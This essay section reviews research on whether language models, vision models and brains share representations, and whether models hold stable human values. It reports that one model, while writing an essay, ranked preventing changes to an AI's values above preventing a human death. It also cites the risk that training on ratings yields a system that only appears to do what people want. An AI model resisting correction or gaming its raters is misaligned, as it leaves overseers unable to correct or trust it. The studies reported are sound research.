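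After this correction, most of the trend towards convergence disappeared from the measures that compare the whole arrangement. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not. The models therefore seem to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Width has little effect on the nearest-neighbour measure because, when it compares the k nearest neighbours of each of n items, the overlap expected by chance is k ÷ (n − 1) however wide the models are.

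### Rough categories and fine detail

A later study seems to contradict this. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found strong global agreement, since the distances between sentences in one model had an average correlation of about 0.53 with those in another over all pairs of sentences. Local agreement was weak, with a correlation of about 0.10 among only the closest sentences.

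The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two studies asked different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement between vision and language models grows as the models improve, while Wu and Khosla asked at what scale language models agree most. Agreement can be highest at one scale even if it is growing only at another. The studies also measured local agreement differently. The local measure that survived in Gröger's study depends only on which items are neighbours, while Wu and Khosla's depends on the order of the distances, which makes it closer to the local measure that did not survive. Some of the drop to 0.10 may also be statistical, since the distances between very similar sentences vary little and small differences between models then matter more.

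Koepke and colleagues add that the neighbourhoods in these experiments were not very local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the closest 1 per cent. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLlama fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. This is still far above chance, but two vision models, or two language models, kept overlaps of 35 to 62 per cent. (The two language models were different sizes of OpenLlama, so high overlap was easier to reach than in Wu and Khosla's varied set.) When they instead kept k, the number of neighbours, at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models hardly changed.

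Their example is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the closest match in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different cars. With captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures, longer captions improved agreement between the models only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail is not the whole explanation.

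Most of the findings arise because models agree on rough categories but arrange the items within each category differently, especially when one model learns from pictures and the other from text.

Researchers also disagree about whether the convergence continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer match vision models more closely, as older ones did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Across 21 language models, they correlated accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the letter experiments, with how closely each model matched a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still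 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length.

So the trend probably does continue, but Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, and the agreement that continues is on rough categories. The trend doesn't extend to every ability either, since accuracy on school maths problems had no significant correlation with the match to the vision model.

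Two systems can have roughly similar internal representations and still make different errors. For example, both can represent Canberra and Sydney as similar because they are Australian cities, yet give different answers when asked for Australia's capital. Wu and Khosla altered sentences while keeping most of the words, and found that changing the scope of logical words reduced agreement between models much more than changing who did what to whom. Two models may therefore agree quite well about a sentence without that agreement depending much on those roles.

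### Predicting brain activity from a model

Comparing a model with a brain takes an extra step because a model represents each word as a list of numbers, while a brain scan measures blood flow in regions of the brain. Researchers usually compute a brain score, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same text.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, calculated brain scores for 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Each recording came in nine parts of about ten minutes. The researchers ran the same text through a language model, mainly a multilingual version of BERT, and took its representation of every word. A statistical procedure then learned from eight of the parts how to combine the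 model's numbers to predict the activity in each of 416 brain regions. Finally it predicted the activity for the ninth part:

brain score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity

The researchers repeated this with each part held out in turn and averaged the results. Even in the best-predicted network of regions, the average never passed 0.038. The scores are low because scans are noisy and much brain activity during a story is unrelated to the words.

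Many researchers therefore divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could get. With a ceiling of 0.32, for example, a correlation of 0.08 becomes a brain score of 0.25. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat noise in the same way.

### What a high brain score depends on

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) tested whether any large network could match brain scans, since the procedure can choose among hundreds or thousands of numbers. The scans came from six people reading 243 sentences. Three of the models had learned from protein sequences instead of text, but their training task, filling in hidden parts of a sequence, was the same as that of some of the language models. With a ceiling of 0.32, the protein models scored at most 0.03, while the language models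 scored between 0.23 and 0.65.

Exposure to language therefore matters a great deal. But a model trained only on proteins cannot represent "dog" and "puppy" as related, so any program with some information about word meanings should outperform it, even one much simpler than a language model.

Yang and colleagues tested such a program, FastText, which gives every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The list for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. In all three languages, these fixed lists predicted brain activity as well as BERT's representations did, or slightly better. A good part of a brain score may therefore reflect the meanings of single words rather than how a model or a person combines them into a sentence.

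The result has limits. BERT's last layer did better than its input layer, which ignores context, and in 46 of the 416 regions the last layer supplied information that the input layer lacked. The story also has simple grammar, and BERT processed only one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models that use context clearly beat fixed word lists.

Comparisons of model layers give another reason for caution about shared computation. Some earlier studies had found that a model's deeper layers best predict activity in the brain regions that handle later stages of language processing, suggesting that models and brains go through the same steps in the same order. Yang and colleagues found that most layers predicted most regions about equally well, and that the best layer for a region in one language was usually not the best in another.

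Better models tend to have higher brain scores. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 models with scans of people looking at pictures, and found a correlation of 0.89 between a language model's performance and its match to the brain. López-Cardona and colleagues, who reviewed 25 studies, also conclude that larger and better models usually match more closely. But in one of those studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed, which looks like the width problem again. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) reports that during training, a model's match to the brain's language regions follows its knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than its world knowledge and reasoning. A high brain score may therefore reveal little about how a model reasons.

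Jia (2026) ran the harshest test so far in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, comparing real model activity with deliberately spoiled versions, such as the same activity shifted in time so that it no longer matched the words. In all 146 cases, these controls could account for the apparent match with brain activity. But Jia's data may have been too weak to reveal a real match. Only 35 of 414 comparisons produced a positive correlation even before the controls, and in one of the three main datasets, one person's brain activity didn't pass as a match for another's.

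Lowering a language model's brain scores can make it worse at language tasks, which suggests that the scores are not only an accident of method. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text as well as before. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way, but with the brain scans in the wrong order, which left the brain scores largely intact. On more than 200 linguistic datasets, the models with lowered brain scores did worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other.

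So the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language. This is unsurprising, because word meanings alone would predict both. Merlin and Toneva's result makes it unlikely that brain scores are merely an artefact, but it doesn't show whether models and people use the information they share in the same way.

### The same representation, used in different ways

An answer depends on more than the representation of the question:

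answer = readout(representation)

The readout is everything the system does to get from the representation to a response, including looking up facts, choosing among candidates and putting the choice into words. Similarity measures compare only the representations. Two systems could have identical representations and give different answers because their readouts differ.

Two libraries, for instance, might shelve the same books in the same order, while one catalogues them by author and title and the other only by author. A comparison of the shelves would show a perfect match, but a reader who knew only a book's title could look it up only in the first library.

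The reversal curse seems to be a gap in what the model has stored, particularly if models store a fact and its reverse separately. The preference for certain letters and some of the letter-counting errors seem to arise later, when the model turns its representations into an answer.

Brain scores have the same limitation, because the statistical procedure behind them can draw on information that the model itself doesn't use. Most of Merlin and Toneva's evidence about linguistic ability shares this limitation, because their tests trained a classifier on each model's internal activity instead of having the model perform a task.

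In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested the split between representation and use by comparing 14 language models on 800 problems in science, maths, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity (CKA) between two models' representations was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and nearly every pair showed a large drop.

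Pairs of models had more similar representations on problems where they gave different answers (a CKA of 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Their representations were also more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong, except in maths, where they were more similar on problems that most got right. Usama and Chang suggest that a maths problem allows few correct methods, so models that solve it have to work in similar ways.

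These results fit the idea that models encode a question alike and then process it differently, but Usama and Chang also found that training had made the models less alike. Average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models, whose weights were still random, and the comparable figure for trained models was 0.612.

The score of 0.875 for the early layers therefore doesn't show that the models had learned the same things, since untrained networks score about as high. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of layers. Gröger's width effect may explain some of the untrained networks' high score, as each representation has thousands of numbers and there were only 800 problems. It can't explain everything, because the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than the trained ones, 59 per cent compared with 44. Usama and Chang attribute the rest to the models' similar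 design.

The low score for the late layers is harder to dismiss, but it may overstate the difference in reasoning. Those layers prepare the next token, and even if two models have reached the same answer, one may be about to write "The" and the other "B".

Usama and Chang also argue that models share information about whether an answer is right but do not use it. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether another model would be right with 66 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have achieved 62.9 per cent. Removing the shared information changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers, a small effect that is to be expected when the researchers had found so little of it.

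The study is good evidence that models can have a high similarity score and still process problems differently. It does little to support the idea that models have learned a common understanding of the problems and then fail to use it. It also compares models only with each other. No equivalent experiment has compared humans and models separately before and after the point of decision, which would be hard to do with brain scans that take about two seconds each.

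### Two readings of the brain evidence

In *Import AI 424*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a neuroscience study from Berlin and Osnabrück as further evidence that AI systems and brains converge on similar ways of representing the world. He writes in the headline that the "inner lives" of language models increasingly map to those of humans.

In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes this passage and rejects it. He accepts some similarities, such as layers of units that detect simple features and combine them into complex ones. But he notes that rockets and cars both have passenger compartments and still move people in quite different ways. Marcus argues that language models lack proper models of the world, and cites errors such as a list of Canadian prime ministers, made with GPT-5, that dates one man's death before his birth.

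Clark is right that the similarity exists and that it tends to increase as models improve. Parra's protein models are good evidence that the similarity depends on language, not just on model size. But "inner lives" goes well beyond what a brain score measures, since fixed lists of numbers for single words can score as well as BERT.

Marcus is right that two systems can share a part without working the same way, as the two libraries also show. His examples are a weaker argument, partly because they come from 2025 models. Also, a model that gives an absurd date may still represent time, since the error could come from how it looks up or writes down the date.

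Clark's and Marcus's readings are partly about different things, since Clark writes about representations and Marcus mostly about what models do with them. Similar representations are also weaker evidence of shared cognition than they first seem. A system that merely imitates text would probably also represent dogs as closer to wolves than to buses, because people write about them that way.

A stronger test would check whether the representations are related to the errors. Researchers could take several hundred models with known brain scores and measure how closely each one's mistakes resemble people's, including whether it favours certain letters or changes its answer with the formatting. If models with higher brain scores made more humanlike mistakes than equally accurate models with lower scores, the shared representations would probably be shaping behaviour in similar ways in models and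 people. If brain scores made no difference, there would be little reason to expect models and people to think alike, despite their similar representations.

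## Whether these biases bear on shared concepts and values

A model doesn't have to think like a person to be safe. It could favour the letter A in multiple-choice questions and fail to reverse facts it has learned, yet still mean roughly what people mean by "cruel" and avoid cruelty. Some people expect training on human text to produce such a model with fairly little extra work. The non-human biases cast much more doubt on some steps of their argument than on others.

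### From human text to human values

The argument goes like this:

1. Human writing contains human concepts and values.
2. A model that predicts this writing well has to represent those concepts and values internally.
3. Later training can draw on these representations, so developers only have to point to them.
4. Developers can therefore make a model behave well more easily than if they had to define good behaviour from scratch.

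The second step is not obvious, because a system can predict something without having a usable concept of it. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a program that simulates every molecule in a forest. The program would predict everything the trees do, but no simple part of it would represent "tree". Yet many neural networks trained only to predict do have a simple internal signal for trees.

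Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Most details of a tree, such as the exact pattern of its bark, have no noticeable effect on anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" summarises the details that do have an effect. Any system that has to predict a lot with limited resources, whether a brain or a network, benefits from that summary.

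Values are a harder case than trees. Wentworth treats them as a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees, and gives a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of them. The third step is less likely to succeed. Developers have only imperfect data on what people want, such as ratings of answers. A system could predict these ratings by using its existing concept of human values or by learning the raters' habits. For it to use the concept, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth puts the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent if the representation exists, and the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10 per cent. The most likely failure is a system that learns to look as if it does what people want.

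Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of the idea mathematically in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about the same environment but explain them with different hidden quantities, and ask when one agent's quantities must be a function of the other's. Roughly, a hidden quantity carries over if it accounts for everything that the parts of the environment have in common, and if one could also work it out with some of the parts missing. For example, a bent coin's bias explains why a thousand tosses resemble each other, and one can estimate it fairly precisely from any few hundred of them.

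The theorem assumes that the two agents already predict alike. Language models predict text, which is only part of what people deal with, and their expectations sometimes differ from a careful person's, as in GPT-4's errors on unlikely messages. So the theorem is a reason to expect shared concepts where people and models agree in their predictions, but it doesn't establish how far that agreement extends.

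### Moral concepts inside models

There is direct evidence that pretraining produces moral concepts of some kind. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven pretrained models and the chatbot version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they calculated a direction in a model's internal activity by subtracting its average activity on other stories from its average on stories about that concern. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. For all five concerns in all seven pretrained models, the direction separated the relevant posts from a baseline of mere social conventions better than chance. The separation was sometimes weak, with the lowest scores just above 0.55 on a measure where guessing gives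 0.5. Later training adjusted these existing concepts. For example, it sharpened care in Llama 3.1 8B and blurred all five in Qwen2.5 7B.

Models also seem to represent moral concepts as a related group. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the directions for different moral concerns overlapped much more than those for comparable non-moral concepts, with an average similarity of 0.26 against 0.013. This arrangement formed early in pretraining. When a model read a dilemma, its activity reflected the conflict between two concerns rather than a settled verdict, so a bias towards "no" could decide the answer.

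Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, drew moral judgements out of pretrained models without any human labels. Their program searched for a set of true-or-false labels for moral claims that did not contradict each other and that scored well on

score = Σ log P(label_i | claim_i, all the other labels)

A high score means that each label is easy for the model to predict from the rest. On 2,024 everyday claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched people's judgements at least 81 per cent of the time in all four models. When the researchers simply asked the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, it did little better than guessing. The method worked less well when the task was to say which of two experiences was more pleasant, where two of the smaller models reached only 60 per cent. (The claims come from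 collections that had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers.)

A model can have a concept without using it as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a task from psychology, asking 21 models to list whatever comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the replies into physical experiences, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations, then checked whether the same words drew the same kinds of reply from models and people. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at over 0.9. The models gave more word associations than people do, and fewer feelings.

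That ceiling is somewhat higher than a single person would reach, because it compares averages over groups. Also, in one of the two experiments the people answered in German and the models in English, though the other experiment gave nearly the same result. The models came much closer to people when they had to rate words directly, for instance on how strongly a word relates to emotion, and fell only about 0.1 short of the human correlation. So the models have the information, but they don't use it as a person would when they write freely.

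### Which step each bias affects

The letter bias and the tendency to answer "no" make values harder to measure, but they barely weaken the second step. They arise mostly when a model has to express a view as a letter or a word, and Huang found stable moral views even where yes-or-no answers varied.

Because of the reversal curse, a model can be able to explain a concept but fail to apply it. Suppose a bank's rules define a "restricted disclosure" as telling one customer about another customer's account, and a model has learned this only in that order, from term to meaning. It could explain the term when asked. But when it was about to tell a customer about somebody else's account, it might not recall that this is called a restricted disclosure and that the bank forbids it. This problem affects the most important values less, because people write about them in both orders. For example, they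 explain what cruelty is, and they also describe acts and then call them cruel. Putting the rules in the prompt would also help, as it does with other facts.

The preference for likely text could affect which values a model acts on. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in the text models learn from, people seldom behave well under bad conditions, and bad experiences often serve as excuses. A model that gives the likely response will then depart from the ethical one. When the researchers read the reasoning of one small model, they found that it treated a moral choice as a question of what someone in that mood would probably do. Because the model may represent human behaviour correctly, this is a problem for the hope that models share human values, and not only for measuring whether they do.

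Self-preference and a bias towards saying yes affect evaluation, and therefore the third step. Developers often use one model to rate the answers that train another. If the rater favours wording like its own, or approves too readily, the new model will learn those biases along with whatever human values the rater represents. The ratings would then misrepresent those values even if the rater had the right concept of them.

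### Whether preferences survive a change of context

If a model has values in any useful sense, they should stay much the same when irrelevant details change. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that they do. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the study, it asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life. The team then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

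P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the difference between two options' utilities into the probability that the model prefers one to the other, so equal utilities give 50 per cent. The utilities fitted the models' preferences well, with a better fit in larger models, and different models had similar utilities. The preferences also stayed similar when the questions were translated into seven languages, the options were relabelled, the capitalisation was changed or unrelated text was added. Mazeika's team concluded that coherent values emerge as models get larger.

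Trhlik and colleagues varied the task in which the choice came up. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between outcomes from a set of 50 such outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or workings above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions in which the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none otherwise.

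The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed with context. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical difference between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. In a separate test, in which Llama 70B compared countries, a change of context had a significant effect in 37 per cent of comparisons and a paraphrase in 10 per cent. These results are consistent with Mazeika's finding that small changes matter little, but they limit what follows from it.

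A model may also have a legitimate reason to answer differently when the task is different. A person who writes a speech for someone else includes the speaker's priorities, and a model that writes a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would contain. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. The distinction matters less for safety than for psychology, since the output is the same in either case.

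Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by making one outcome gradually better. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. An invented example would run from two enemies agreeing to talk, through a ceasefire, to a lasting peace. Each version competed against 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of wins from the weakest version to the strongest, a coherent model should satisfy

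p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average the 16 set-ups did so only 59.5 per cent of the time. These are the figures for the models that ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

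When two versions of the same outcome were compared directly, the models chose the stronger one 97.3 per cent of the time. The failures appeared only when the versions were compared with other outcomes. The full GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the mini version, contrary to Mazeika's claim that larger models are more coherent. Reasoning helped all three GPT models a good deal, but it made GLM-4.5 worse.

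The test counts a single small dip as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. But it passes a perfectly flat curve, so a model can score well even if its responses don't vary with how good the outcome is. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of comparisons with a clear trend, 58 per cent, so its lead may be partly due to flat curves.

Before asking models to make a moral choice, Shaw and colleagues showed them a short, unrelated story, for example about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In hard dilemmas, the stories shifted the probability of a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of acting morally by 30 points. Most of that drop seems to have come from having extra text in the prompt, since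 unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model when compared with neutral ones. The mood of the story did matter on another set of questions, where Gemma 3 4B called other people's actions wrong far more often after an unpleasant story. The models were mostly very small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large one.

A much larger study suggests that models' values are stable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied widely around a stable centre. For most models, this centre was further from every country's centre than any two countries' centres were from each other. Many models' answers also varied less than those of the people in any country. This last comparison is a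 little unfair, because one person asked repeatedly would also vary less than a whole country.

Most of these results are compatible if a context, like the answer format in Huang's experiments, modestly shifts a preference that is otherwise fairly stable. Take two outcomes whose σ is 1, and a context that shifts the difference between them by 0.5. If A starts 0.2 ahead of B, the chance of choosing A falls from 56 to 42 per cent and the ranking reverses. If A starts 3 ahead, the chance only falls from 98 to 96 per cent. Rankings will therefore look stable in a test that includes both nuclear war and small sums of money, but unstable in a test of close calls. Consistent with this, the preferences of Trhlik's models were most stable for world events such as nuclear war. This does not explain Llama 3.2 3B, whose preferences changed even in easy cases.

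### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even a stable and accurate representation of human values would not make a model act on them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity along their direction for a moral concern, its answers to a moral questionnaire gave that concern more weight. Pushing the opposite way had the opposite effect, and both results held for nearly every model and concern. This is good evidence that the representations influence answers, as the third step requires. But developers, or anyone else with access to the weights, could use the same representations to make a moral concern influence a model less.

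Language models' stated values match their choices only slightly less well than people's do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models also responded to 3,000 situations from Reddit in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between the values a model professed and the values it chose was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 in the 47 people who took both tests.

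In the Reddit situations, the models' average priorities correlated with people's at 0.99. This is compatible with Zhang's finding that models lie outside the human range, because a correlation compares the pattern of priorities and not their strength. Models can rank benevolence above power, as people do, but by a wider margin. The correlation may also be weak evidence about values, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the options. If the option that expressed power was usually bad advice, anyone sensible would avoid it, whatever their values.

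How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and then had them choose between actions in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the value rankings from the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. Forcing a choice had apparently made the model state preferences that it hardly had. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined so often that the correlation dropped to around zero or below.

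Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into the prompt before the dilemmas, and its choices often matched the ranking less well than without this reminder. If a list of values in the prompt doesn't reliably govern a model's choices, we can't assume that a representation of values in its weights does.

### When a verdict triggers an action

Biases that arise only in the output matter little to a psychologist who wants to know what a model represents, but they matter more when a program acts on that output. Suppose a hospital's software asks a model which of two patients to see first and reads only the letter of the answer. If a bias toward one letter decides one case in 50, a short test would probably miss it, but over 10,000 cases it would decide the order of treatment 200 times. In those cases, the model might have given a different answer in a longer reply, but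 the software would not have used it.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested this kind of decision with moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each case in ways meant to keep the facts the same, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their decisions 28.6 per cent of the time. Describing the case in terms of a particular value had the largest effects. Stressing the immediate effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other also changed decisions, especially in triage, where it reversed 78.8 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions.

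These numbers are close to a worst case, because the researchers aimed each rewrite at the option that the model had not chosen. Some rewrites also seem to change more than the presentation, as when a post with a harmful ideology becomes a contested idea that opens a debate. The results for plain paraphrases, which took no side, may be more worrying. These paraphrases reversed about 18 per cent of decisions on average across the published results, and up to 42 per cent for Llama in triage. A developer might well choose small models to sort thousands of cases because they are cheap.

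For such uses, a model that shares human values but reports them unreliably can be as harmful as one with slightly different values, but unreliable reporting is easier to fix. Software can ask each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. This would catch many errors caused by the options' letters or positions, but not a bias that survives the swap, such as a model judge's preference for its own text.

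### Whether people are any steadier

A natural reply is that people's values are unstable too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some philosophers and psychologists, called situationists, conclude that character explains much less of people's behaviour than most people think. Critics dispute the experiments or argue that steady virtue exists but is rare.

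*Knowing But Not Doing* contains a more direct comparison. Its human participants saw five of the Reddit situations twice, with the four options reordered, and chose the same option only 69.4 per cent of the time. Boredom probably played a part, since they had more than a hundred situations to get through. Even so, nobody would conclude that these people had no values. If the reply is right, unstable answers can't show that models have no values either, and a fair test would have to show that models change their answers more than people do, or for stranger reasons.

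The reply is less reassuring about safety than about psychology. People's lapses are partly independent, so a hospital can reduce the effect of one doctor's lapse by asking a second doctor, but a second copy of the same model is likely to have the same lapse. Another company's model may not help much either. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries on questions such as which has cooler people, all five models, from four companies, moved towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when given no context.
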